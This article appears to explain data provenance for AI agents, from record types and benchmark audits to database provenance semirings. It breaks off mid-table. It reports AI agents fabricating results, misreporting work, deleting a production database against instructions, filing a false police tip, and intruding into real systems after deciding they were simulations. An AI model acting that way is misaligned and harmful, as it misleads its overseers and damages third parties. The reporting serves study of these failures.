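# Data provenance for AI agents: telling synthetic, copied and authoritative records apart

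## What makes a record synthetic, replicated or canonical

Data provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and what produced it. Scientists use it to repeat an analysis, auditors use it to trace a figure back to the entries behind it, and database researchers have developed methods for computing it automatically. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a common model for describing provenance. A newer use is in AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools, reading their results and taking actions. Many of those tools return data that somebody else stored, so the agent has to decide which data to rely on.

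Telling records apart is hard inside a company. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions from OpenAI's data platform, which then held about 70,000 datasets. The count had reached 90,000 by May 2026, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), based on an interview with the head of the platform team. Many of the tables look nearly the same. Two may both have a column of user numbers, while only one includes logged-out users, and a model that has only the column names picks the wrong table. Descriptions by the tables' owners helped but were not enough. Xu and colleagues write that to tell tables apart, one has to "understand how they were created and where they originate", so the team has a second AI system read the code that produces each table.

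OpenAI's look-alike tables differ mainly in what they cover, while others differ in whether they are authoritative. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google platform that simulates companies to test data agents. Its simulated warehouses keep authoritative tables next to backups, old snapshots and staging tables, which hold data on its way to release. Agents also create more versions of tables. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) recommends that agents running experiments in parallel write their results to "data branches", which are separate versions of the company's tables. Business users' questions then match tables in several active branches at once.

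A company holds prepaid credit for its customers and uses an agent to handle refunds. Customer C-17 closes the account and asks for the money back. The agent searches for C-17 and gets three rows. The first has a balance of 120 and comes from the ledger, the database where the company books payments. The second also has 120, because a nightly job copied the ledger row into the data warehouse, a separate database for reports. The third has a balance of 900. A developer's script wrote it months ago to test the refund screen, using a customer number that happened to be real. All three rows have the same columns and plausible values. If the agent pays out the balance in the test row, the company loses 780.

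Each row is a record, meaning a unit of stored data that an agent may rely on, including a document or a note that the agent saved for itself. The rows differ in their provenance, which Moreau and Missier define to include the people, institutions, things and activities that produced, influenced or delivered a piece of data. Lineage is the part of provenance that lists the inputs and transformations from which a record came. For the warehouse row, those are the ledger row and the nightly job. Usage varies. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance research on language models, objects to treating the two words as synonyms and reserves "provenance" for the origin and creation of data and "lineage" for its changes over time. The W3C model, PROV, covers both under "provenance", and a refund agent needs both kinds of information. PROV also uses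 "agent" more widely, for anything that bears responsibility for an activity, including a person or an organisation. A language-model agent falls under its subtype "software agent", which means running software.

### Three separate questions

"Synthetic", "replicated" and "canonical" describe different things about a record, and are not grades on a single scale from fake to official. "Synthetic" describes how the record arose, "replicated" describes its relation to another record, and "canonical" describes a status that people have given it.

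A record is synthetic if it came from a program or model and not from the event or measurement it appears to describe. Software writes almost every row in a modern database, so a program's involvement alone doesn't make a record synthetic. The ledger row is not synthetic, because the program wrote 120 when C-17 paid money in, but the test row is, because the script wrote 900 with no payment behind it. A monthly total that a program adds up from real payments is not synthetic either, since it is derived from those payments. Some of the generators that Zhang and colleagues review produce new rows that match the statistical distribution of an existing table. Even if that table describes real customers, the new rows are synthetic because none of them describes a particular customer. Language models now write whole datasets, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that invented content in them is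 difficult to detect without human supervision. PROV has no ready-made type for synthetic records. A PROV description can name the activity that generated a row, such as a test run, but the reader has to infer from that whether the row is synthetic.

A record is replicated if it copies or rewords another record and therefore adds no independent evidence. PROV has a relation for this called quotation, which it defines as the repetition of some or all of a thing, by its original author or by someone else. Following these links back leads to the root source, which is the original observation, measurement or entry. The nearest PROV concept is the primary source, something that an agent with direct experience of the matter produced at the time. Moreau and Missier made primary source a relation between two things because the same item can be a primary source for one thing and not for another. For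 example, the ledger row is the primary source for the balance in the warehouse, but the bank's own entry would be a better candidate for whether C-17's money arrived.

A record does not necessarily derive from everything used in the process of making it. In Moreau and Missier's example, a painter mixes a colour that never touches the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, if an agent reads all three C-17 rows and then saves a note with the figure 120, a log of what it read will list the test row even if that row contributed nothing to the note.

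Kleppmann (2017) points out in *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, a textbook on database systems, that derived data such as caches and indexes are strictly redundant but often essential for fast reads, so replication is not a defect in itself. But copies go out of date. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a coffee shop starts recording milk choices on the third day, and the change leaves behind a snapshot of the transactions table from that date. The snapshot correctly shows what the table held then, but it gives the wrong answer to any question about the second week.

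A record is canonical if an organisation or community has designated it as the authoritative version for a given fact. The database designated to hold the canonical version of a kind of record is the system of record. Olivet Nazarene University's *Data Governance and Systems of Record* (2025) permits only one for any given field, however many systems hold that field. Data then often flow from the authoritative system into a warehouse for reporting, as Dartmouth's *Source Systems* describes, and C-17's warehouse row was created this way. The term "source of truth" is ambiguous. Kleppmann treats it as another name for the system of record, whereas Kosinski, in *System of record vs. source of truth*, written for IBM, uses it for a store that combines data from several systems of record. In Kosinski's sense, the source of truth for C-17 could well be the warehouse, in which case an agent told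 to "prefer the source of truth" would use the copy.

A record is canonical because people treat it as the authoritative version, not because of anything it contains. Kleppmann writes that the distinction between a system of record and a derived one depends on how people use a database, not on the database software. For identity data, NIST's *Authoritative Source*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, states that a policy decision often determines which sources are authoritative. OpenAI moved 90,000 tables between two cloud providers in roughly two months. ByteByteGo reports that throughout the changeover the team had to know which copy of each table was authoritative, because jobs that depended on the table might otherwise read stale data. Two copies could be identical except that the team had designated one of them as authoritative.

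A canonical record can be a copy. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) describes a test collection that has "production", staging and testing versions of each duplicated table. The production version counts as authoritative, although it is an exact duplicate of an earlier table.

A canonical record can also be wrong. Kleppmann writes that if the system of record and another system disagree, the value in the system of record is correct "by definition". The US Department of Energy's *Authoritative Data Source* has a similar rule for identity information, under which the authoritative source is "considered to be the most accurate" when systems conflict. These rules determine which system's value to accept, but they don't establish whether that value matches the facts. If C-17 was owed 210 and a clerk typed 120, the ledger row is still canonical, even though both it and the matching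 warehouse copy are wrong.

A record can belong to more than one class. If the nightly job also copies the test row, the warehouse copy is both synthetic and replicated, and 900 now appears as often as 120.

| Row for C-17 | How it arose | Relation to other rows | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger row, 120 | From the customer's payments | Original entry | Canonical |
| Warehouse row, 120 | From the customer's payments, through the ledger | Replicated | Not canonical |
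| Test row, 900 | Synthetic | Original entry | Not canonical |
| Warehouse copy of the test row, 900 | Synthetic | Replicated | Not canonical |

### Authenticity, integrity and truth

Archivists have long faced the related problem of deciding when to trust a document. The entry *authenticity* in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be" and is free from tampering or corruption. This definition combines two properties that an agent should treat separately, because they require different checks. Authenticity, in the narrower sense, concerns who issued the record, while integrity concerns whether it has been altered since.

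Whether a record's content is correct is a separate question. Archivists call this reliability, which InterPARES (2004) describes as the ability of a record to stand for the facts it is about. The record's creator alone is responsible for it. Assessing it means asking how complete the record is, how competent and trustworthy its author was, and how much control there was over the process of creation. A digital signature shows none of these things. A signature on the ledger row can show that the ledger system issued the row and that nobody has changed it, but it does not reveal the clerk's typing error. Similarly, an attestation, meaning a signed statement by an identified party about how a record came to be, identifies who vouches for the account, but the account may still be mistaken.

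A record can be authentic, intact or true without being all three. The mistyped ledger row is authentic and intact but false. If the nightly job cuts off the last digit, the warehouse row is no longer intact, even though it came from the ledger. A forged ledger row that happens to hold the right balance is true but not authentic. The test row is authentic as a test row, because the developer's script did issue it, and it is intact, because nobody has changed it since. It misleads only because it appears in a search result without being marked as a test, so it looks like a customer's balance. A check that covered only whether the row had been altered and whether it came from one of the company's own systems would accept it.

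### Four conditions for provenance to help

For provenance to keep the refund agent away from the 900, four things have to hold:

1. Whoever or whatever created the record stated its origin truthfully.
2. That information survived copying and transformation.
3. It reached the point of decision.
4. The agent, or the software around it, acted on it.

If any one of the four conditions fails, the others are useless. If each held for nine records in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about two in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Independence is a simplification, because a careless organisation will probably fail at several together. Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee a correct refund either, since the clerk's erroneous record meets them all.

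No provenance format can by itself ensure that people record provenance truthfully. Moreau and Missier state that PROV does not specify the conditions under which one thing derives from another; it takes derivations as determined "by unspecified means". A companion specification adds constraints that can expose an inconsistent description, but a false description can still be consistent. PROV's partial remedy is the bundle, a named set of provenance statements that can have its own provenance. If Bob saw a report being created and Alice saw it being revised, their accounts can go in separate bundles, each attributed to its source, so that a reader can decide how far to trust each one. This still depends on someone identifying Bob and Alice honestly. In the refund company, the most likely failure is accidental: the developer built the script from a template that fills in "ledger" as the origin.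 Someone who wanted the agent to pay out 900 would enter the same word deliberately.

Recording where data came from is more reliable than reconstructing it later. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish systems that carry source information along while they produce an answer from systems that look for a supporting source once the answer exists. They judge that the second kind only simulates tracing. A search for a source that matches the 900 would find the warehouse copy of the test row, and the match would look like confirmation.

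Correct information about a record's origin can also be lost when the record moves. The InterPARES Trust entry cites an archival finding that the authenticity of electronic records is under threat whenever they move between persons, systems or applications, and whenever an organisation stores them offline or replaces the hardware or software that holds them. A company's data move between systems every night. Suppose the test row carries a provenance label, a machine-readable tag that states its origin or level of trust. If the nightly job copies the customer number and the balance but not the label, the warehouse will hold two unlabelled rows for C-17. Worse, an agent might read the test row and save a note titled "C-17 account summary". This hides the untrusted origin behind a more trusted name, which is known as provenance laundering.

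A rule like Olivet's, with one system of record per field, helps an agent only if the agent can see it. Zhang and colleagues report that data catalogs, the indexes in which companies describe their tables, are rarely complete, because organisations often leave new tables undocumented or keep the definitions in documents that never reach the catalog. Even when the catalog is complete, the agent may not see all of it. OpenAI's agent, as Xu and colleagues explain, retrieves only the most relevant parts of its prepared descriptions for each question. An accurate note about a table's origin doesn't improve the answer if the agent fails to retrieve it.

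Finally, a model can still pay out 900 when its input contains the word "test", but the surrounding software can do some of the provenance checking. OpenAI's team at first gave its agent all past queries as examples, which did not work because most of them were one-off explorations. The team then ranked the queries by trustworthiness, with those behind heavily used dashboards at the top, and ByteByteGo reports that the model began to copy the good patterns instead of the bad ones. This ranking takes provenance into account before the model reads anything. A refund system could be stricter and refuse to pay on any row without a ledger label, whatever the model concludes.

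## Incidents and audits in which agents used or produced false records

In the refund example, the false row was already in the database when the agent searched for it. In many documented cases the agent wrote the false record itself, often because it could not get the real data. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers give an agent a task and then inspect the files it produced. Incidents in live systems are fewer, and what happened is often harder to establish.

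### Data invented when the real source fails

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 30 published physics papers. For each task, the agent received one paper, wrote the code from scratch and delivered its numbers as data files. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so the graders had correct outputs to compare with. The team tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times on each task. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering what the task asked for but only 21% for the accuracy of the data. No agent reproduced any paper to the benchmark's standard, a score above 90% on every dimension.

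Some of the inaccurate files came from bugs, but in several tasks the agents had fabricated the data. Qiu and colleagues describe a consistent sequence. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which then crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly. The agent then fills the output files from a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or numbers typed straight into the code, without looking for the cause of the failure. In one task, on a method for simulating many interacting quantum particles, the agent wrote most of the simulation, but the scripts for the figures computed their data from exponential decay formulas with preset decay constants instead of using it. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

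The instructions had explicitly forbidden typed-in outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from early instructions over a long run. This fits the sequence they saw, but they didn't test it separately. They report the pattern in "several tasks" without giving an exact count, so PRBench doesn't measure how common it is.

The first of the four conditions for provenance to help failed here, because the agent misstated the record's origin when it created it. Delivering a data file as the result of a simulation implies that the simulation ran. The files had the right format, and Qiu and colleagues note that the fabrication was hard to detect from them alone. But anyone who read the figure scripts would have found the typed-in constants.

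A much higher figure comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark found "fabricated or invalidated experimental results" in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure combines fabricated results with invalid results from experiments the agent may really have run, so it is not the share of cases in which an agent made up its data.

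Alfaqeeh and colleagues set out to distinguish invented numbers from misplaced ones. They used the files from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to recent scientific work. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Its records gave little support to commentators, who tended to call the failures fabrication. The judge had found mismatches between code and paper in 52% of its checks for that problem, but hard-coded values in only 1% of its checks for them.

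The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 traced back to the right result and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 were in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, though the agent may have computed them without saving them or taken them from earlier publications. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already certified, so 53 in 211 is not itself an error rate. When the sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, 81% of the unsupported ones came from the wrong source. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method, but the value belonged to the baseline. A reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 appeared only in a log line recording that a step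 had taken 1.57 seconds.

The result files correctly recorded which run had produced each value, but the agent lost that information when it moved the value into the paper. This kind of misattribution needs a different remedy from fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them, and expect this to remove most of the misattribution.

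The study also shows that checking whether a number exists is not enough. A simple search for the value anywhere in the agent's files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The warehouse copy of the 900 balance is misleading in the same way, because it seems to confirm the test row. The team's own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching result, and tests whether slightly altered values would match equally well. It certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were traceable. It wrongly accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while a language model shown the candidate evidence accepted 19. However, more than half of the numbers the checker did not certify in the held-out sample were traceable, so a failed check calls for further investigation but does not prove that a number is false.

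How often agents invent results seems to depend heavily on the model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight systems on the same 100 research tasks, and an AI judge examined the code, logs, data and reports from all 800 runs. The judge found invented results in three runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. It also found that in 72% of all runs, the method described in the report did not match the code that ran. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed fairly well with human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The paper does not report agreement for each type of failure, so the error in the counts of invented results is unknown.

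Fei and colleagues' example of an invented result is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The agent needed figures on weight gain from a published trial. Its web tool returned a message that the figures were inside images it could not read, and that it could not "fabricate or estimate" them. The agent then wrote a script that calculated averages from fragments of text and an assumed weight gain for the control group. It pooled these with other data and reported effect sizes, confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. Fei and colleagues call the case borderline because some of the inputs were genuine published values and the agent described the step as "reconstruction". That description was honest but incomplete. The script recorded where the inputs came from, but a pooled effect looks equally precise whether its inputs were measured or assumed, so someone who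 read only the result could not have known that some were assumed.

Sometimes an agent has the information but does not act on it, which is a failure of the fourth condition. In 660 of the 800 runs, according to the judge, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own review and delivered the work without fixing it. One agent found that a simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. It then noticed that the network had barely learned anything and wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Fei and colleagues treat this group of failures as lower-confidence because they are harder to judge than a mismatch between two files. If the 660 figure is roughly right, agents often use records they have identified as suspect.

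### Fallbacks, empty results and mislabelled copies

The software around an agent can also supply false data. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for earth-science data. After a failed download, agents put random numbers in variables named like climate-model output. In another run, every free route to an archive failed, and the last one ended at a payment page. The agent invented the fields it could not download, and a person noticed only when reading the final answer.

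Some of the group's early tools had the same fault. When they couldn't reach their real source, they returned stand-in data, known as synthetic fallbacks. These included made-up climate averages, which the tools presented with high confidence and attributed to real datasets. In the refund company, the equivalent would be a balance tool that returns a typical balance whenever the ledger is offline and labels it as coming from the ledger.

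The team has now banned all synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its source must return an explicit failure naming what is missing. A separate checker reads the agent's code before it runs and blocks random numbers that stand in for data. It has already caught real attempts. The ban addresses the first condition directly, because an agent can report the origin of its data truthfully only if "no data" is an acceptable answer, and it can't give that answer if its tool always returns something.

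A failure message helps only if it reaches the place where the decision is made. In two cases, a system had evidence of a failure but did not pass it on to the reader. In the first, the climate data arrived as an empty table, and the system wrote a fluent answer without any climate-model data and without warning the user. In the second, a software update broke the literature search component. The system recorded each crash as "no relevant documents found", so nobody noticed the outage until a later review of the logs found 28 identical errors.

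Ordinary copying caused other failures. One tool labeled its saved downloads by variable, years and region, but not by month. When it later received a request for the whole year, it returned a saved file that covered only June to August. The file was an accurate copy of genuine data, but it didn't match the request, and it became the baseline for comparing several climate models.

An agent can also replace one real dataset with another. A regional study selected ten climate models, three of them for their high resolution. In a follow-up session, an agent swapped those three for standard-resolution versions without disclosing it and presented the set as "the ten selected models". In a different study, an agent made a similar swap but logged it, so a reviewer could find the change. Kuznetsov and colleagues collected these incidents to illustrate failure modes, so they warn against using them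 to infer how often such failures occur.

### Invented records in live systems

In the audits, the false data mostly stayed in the researchers' own files. By contrast, in July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats this as real data loss but describes only the deletion. Reports of the incident also mentioned user records that the agent had invented, which are less well established. If the agent did create them, they may have been more dangerous than the deletion for any later agent, which would get an error from a missing database but could mistake invented users for real customers.

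On 18 July 2026, an agent built by the AI company Anthropic submitted a false murder tip in Philadelphia through a public web portal for information on unsolved cases. The police confirmed the incident. The agent claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. bdnews24.com's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays a BBC report, describes the information as "entirely fabricated". According to the police, the tip was an unintended consequence of an automated test the agent was running on randomly selected websites. Spam filters caught it before it reached an investigator.

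Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and shut down the test. It told the police on 7 October. That week it also published a report on several kinds of unintended action by its agents, which had affected several US government agencies, including the White House. The State Department said that an Anthropic agent had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website, none of which the department processed.

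The tip clearly failed the first condition because it was written as an eyewitness account and there was no witness. A public tip line has to accept what strangers say about themselves, so the police had little chance of checking the tip's origin when it arrived, but the filter stopped it anyway. Anthropic, which was in the best position to know where the tip came from, did not know for ten weeks.

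### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The opposite mistake, in which an agent treats something real as invented, caused more serious harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests of its Claude models' hacking ability. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. In fact, they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

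Anthropic began checking its past tests after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, carried out the four runs against one company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In every run, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

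Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package in a public registry. It considered early on whether its environment was real, and wrote that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections and because the date on the systems was 2026. The certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, were genuine. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

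The third model, an unreleased research model, also assumed for most of its run that the machines it reached were simulated, and it broke into one company's application. It later realised that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

All three models started with a false statement about origin from the source they had most reason to trust. Appearance could not correct it, because test designers routinely make fictional targets look realistic. The research model revised its conclusion because of who owned the machine, which is provenance information. Mythos 5 also had provenance information, in the form of a certificate attesting to a website's identity. But an attestation is useful only to a reader who knows which issuers to trust, and Mythos 5 treated an unfamiliar issuer as a sign of a fake. Opus 4.7 reached the right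 conclusion about the system but continued anyway, so the fourth condition also failed for it.

These incidents are not enough to rank the models. The newest model behaved best, but each faced a different scenario, two of them in a single run, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident of a trend. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the events. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and at the time of publication it was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

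Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Data needs to be labeled just as clearly. A real ledger labeled "test" is at least as dangerous as an unlabeled test row, because an agent that treats the ledger as test data has no reason to be careful with it.

### False records planted or left by others

None of the incidents above is a clear case of a deployed agent acting on a false record that an outsider had planted. Researchers have planted false datasets in experiments, but a clear public case would require a known false record, evidence that the agent relied on it, and a decision that followed. Such cases may well exist, and their absence here does not show that they are rare.

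In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. This is the closest case in Kumar and colleagues' paper, but the email redirected the assistant's behaviour rather than giving it a false fact. Kumar and colleagues class the case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

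The incident classification would make planted data hard to find. It sorts the triggers of incidents into eight families, such as malicious components and instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, but none is for false data. A forged invoice that an agent paid could be filed under hidden instructions or in the residual "other" family, which holds 113 records. A separate code covers corrupted memory or context, but its definition does not distinguish false facts from planted instructions. Victims may also have difficulty finding planted data, because a convincing planted record looks like any other row.

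Accidental errors in other people's data are easier to document. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the precipitation files from one climate model are labelled with a unit that doesn't match their values. Their software now corrects for this, after two earlier interpretations that contradicted each other, but nothing in the files shows which interpretation is right. An agent that trusted the label would get every value wrong. In another case, a search for natural hazards in a coastal city prone to storm surges returned "no disasters recorded for this location" because the source had a gap in its coverage. The system repeated the phrase in its answers, where a member of the public would take it to mean the city was safe.

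### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happens, but not how often. Kumar and colleagues' registry illustrates the problem, because they tried harder than most to count carefully. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate reports. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Without that step, the total would have been about 24% too high.

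The Philadelphia tip shows how such duplicates arise. The bdnews24.com article repeats the BBC's report, which repeats what the police said, so the two articles contain only one account of the event.

Merging duplicates does not show how many events went undisclosed, because the sources were not a random sample and their overlap cannot be used to estimate that number. Safeguards that work are seldom reported, and a few publishers have a large influence on the results. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share rises to 31% without the largest single source, a website run by an independent researcher, and to 40% without the ten largest.

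The share of events that caused real harm also depends on how events become public. Of the 92 failures in the full registry that happened without an attacker, 87 caused real harm. Of the 199 weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed responsibly, only two did. If researchers reported more weaknesses next year, the share would fall even if agents were no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore refuse to treat any of their counts as a failure rate, which is to their credit, since their employer sells security products for agents.

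Every record in the registry needs a source that the team retrieved and an exact quotation from it. This shows that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is true.

Case reports can help identify gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. An attacker supplies the trigger in every test, so the set would miss all 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker. Most of the incidents in this section, including the random climate data and the murder tip, also involved no attacker.

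The rate at which models mistake a real system for a simulated one should be calculated from all the runs in which they could have made that mistake, including those in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic has not published that number of runs. Its incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but in many of those runs the model may never have encountered a real system that it could mistake for a simulated one.

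## How databases compute where a result came from

In several of these incidents, a value's origin was recorded somewhere, but the agent or its tools lost track of it when they moved the value. Databases can avoid that loss for many kinds of operations. A query in a language such as SQL specifies exactly how to combine tables, so software can work out which input rows led to each output row. Researchers have defined "led to" in several ways, and some definitions are much more useful than others for deciding whether to trust a result.

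Most of the theory covers queries built from four operations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition. Projection keeps some of the columns and merges any rows that are now identical. A join combines matching rows from two tables, such as rows with the same customer number. A union pools the rows of two tables.

### Rows, witnesses and cells

*Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, by Cui and Widom, gives an early definition of lineage, which they built into a prototype warehouse at Stanford. For a single operation, they define the lineage of an output row as the largest subsets of the input tables that meet two conditions. Running the operation on these subsets alone must return exactly that output row. Every row in them must also contribute, meaning that the operation still returns something when that row is the only one taken from its table. For longer queries, they apply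 the definition one operation at a time, from the output back to the original tables.

In their example, a query computes an investor's list of promising industries from share prices, company earnings and the investor's own purchases. The investor wants to know why the computer industry is on the list. The lineage of that entry consists of one computer company's share price, its earnings and the investor's two purchases of its shares. The tables contain a second computer company, but none of its rows are in the lineage because it failed the query's conditions.

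The warehouse finds these rows by generating a second query, which joins the source tables again and keeps only the rows behind the selected result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of the field, calls this the lazy approach, because the system does no extra work until somebody asks where a result came from. The eager approach attaches annotations to the data while the query runs. This takes extra time and storage on every query, but it still works after the source data have been deleted. If the refund company's developer deletes the test row after a nightly job has copied it, a lazy trace of the copy can't find the original row, but an eager annotation would still identify it.

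Lineage does not show which input rows could be removed without losing the result. In one of the survey's examples, a query on a travel portal lists the agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours is on the list because of its row in the agency table and the rows for its two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. All three rows are in its lineage, but the agency row and either tour would have been enough. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, captured this with why-provenance, which is a set of witnesses. Each witness is a set of input rows sufficient to produce the output row. BayTours has two witnesses: its agency row with the Santa Cruz tour, and its agency row with the Monterey tour. If the Monterey tour turns out to be a test entry, why-provenance shows that BayTours stays on the list.

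Adding irrelevant rows to a witness leaves it sufficient, so the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. The definition therefore includes only a small collection of witnesses, chosen so that every other witness contains a witness from this collection.

Buneman and colleagues also defined the where-provenance of a value, which is the set of cells from which the query copied it. A total has none, because the query computes it instead of copying it. Where-provenance can differ between equivalent queries. In the travel example, both tables hold the agency's name, and a query can take it from either. Cheney and colleagues show that the two versions return the same rows on any database but trace the name to different tables. An agent that writes its own SQL could therefore give two different origins for the same "C-17", depending on which of two joined tables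 it named first. DBNotes, a system for carrying annotations through queries, has a setting that avoids this by collecting the origins under all equivalent versions of a query.

### From sets of rows to polynomials

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) started from a case where the set of contributing rows isn't enough to tell two results apart. Their query returned two output rows, and input rows r and s contributed to both. But the query could derive one output row from r alone and the other from s alone, so somebody who trusted r less than s would want to treat the two results differently. Green and colleagues therefore recorded how the query combined its input rows, which became known as how-provenance.

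Every input row is annotated with a token, a letter that stands for it. When a join combines two rows, the output row's annotation is the product of their annotations. When a union or a projection produces the same output row in more than one way, its annotation is the sum of the annotations for each way. The result is a polynomial in which products represent rows used together and plus signs separate alternatives. The two output rows in the example have the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The first describes three derivations, two that use row r twice and one that uses r and s together.

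The annotations must come from a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the rules of school arithmetic. The order and grouping of terms make no difference, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction and division need not exist. Query optimisers use certain identities to rearrange a query into a faster one, and Green and colleagues proved that these identities hold for annotated tables if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring. The identities do not include the rule that the union of a table with itself is the same table, so the 2 in 2r² does not disappear.

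In the refund company, let a stand for C-17's ledger row, with its balance of 120, and s for the test row, with its balance of 900. Let c stand for C-17's row in the customer table, which holds the name and bank details. The agent's query pools the balances from the ledger, the warehouse and the test data, and joins them to the customer table.

Suppose first that the database tracked provenance when the nightly job copied the ledger. Copying a row does not change its annotation, so the warehouse row also carries a. The union finds 120 twice and adds the annotations, and the join multiplies the sum by c:

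(a + a) · c = 2ac

The balance of 900 comes only from the test row, so its annotation is sc.

Many copies are made by software that the database cannot observe. If the nightly job exports the ledger to a file and loads the file into another system, the warehouse row arrives without an annotation and gets a new token, b. The annotation of the 120 is then

(a + b) · c = ac + bc

This looks like two derivations from two different sources, although the stored values are the same as before.

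Setting s to 0 shows what would remain without the test data. The annotation sc becomes 0, so the 900 is no longer in the result, and 2ac does not change. But this works only if every copy of the test row carries the token s. Suppose the nightly job copied the test row too. If the database tracked the copy, the annotation of the 900 is 2sc and still becomes 0. If the copy arrived untracked and got its own token d, the annotation is sc + dc, and setting s to 0 leaves dc. The agent still sees a balance of 900, but the annotation no longer links it to the test row. Corrections have the same problem. If the company withdraws a mistaken ledger row, setting a to 0 removes a result annotated 2ac, but a result annotated ac + bc remains, with the annotation bc.

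### Trust, counts and clearance from one polynomial

A database can store the polynomials and replace the letters with values later. Green and colleagues proved that this gives the same answer as running the query on those values from the start. In their example, setting r to 5 and s to 1 in 2r² + rs gives 55, which is the number of copies of the output row the query returns if the input table contains row r five times and row s once.

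The values can come from any commutative semiring, not just numbers, so the same polynomial can answer several questions. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, a conference talk (Tannen, 2017), gives an example in which a zoologist combines notes on what cats eat with notes on the colours of their prey, and one conclusion has two derivations. If the values are confidence scores, multiplying within each derivation and keeping the higher result gives 0.72. If the values are the prices of the notes, adding within each derivation and keeping the lower total gives 16 dollars. For the C-17 query, with a secret ledger row, a confidential customer row and a public test row, three such questions have the following answers.

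| Question | Values of a, c and s | Sum becomes | Product becomes | Balance of 120 (2ac) | Balance of 900 (sc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the result trusted? | yes, yes, no | or | and | yes | no |
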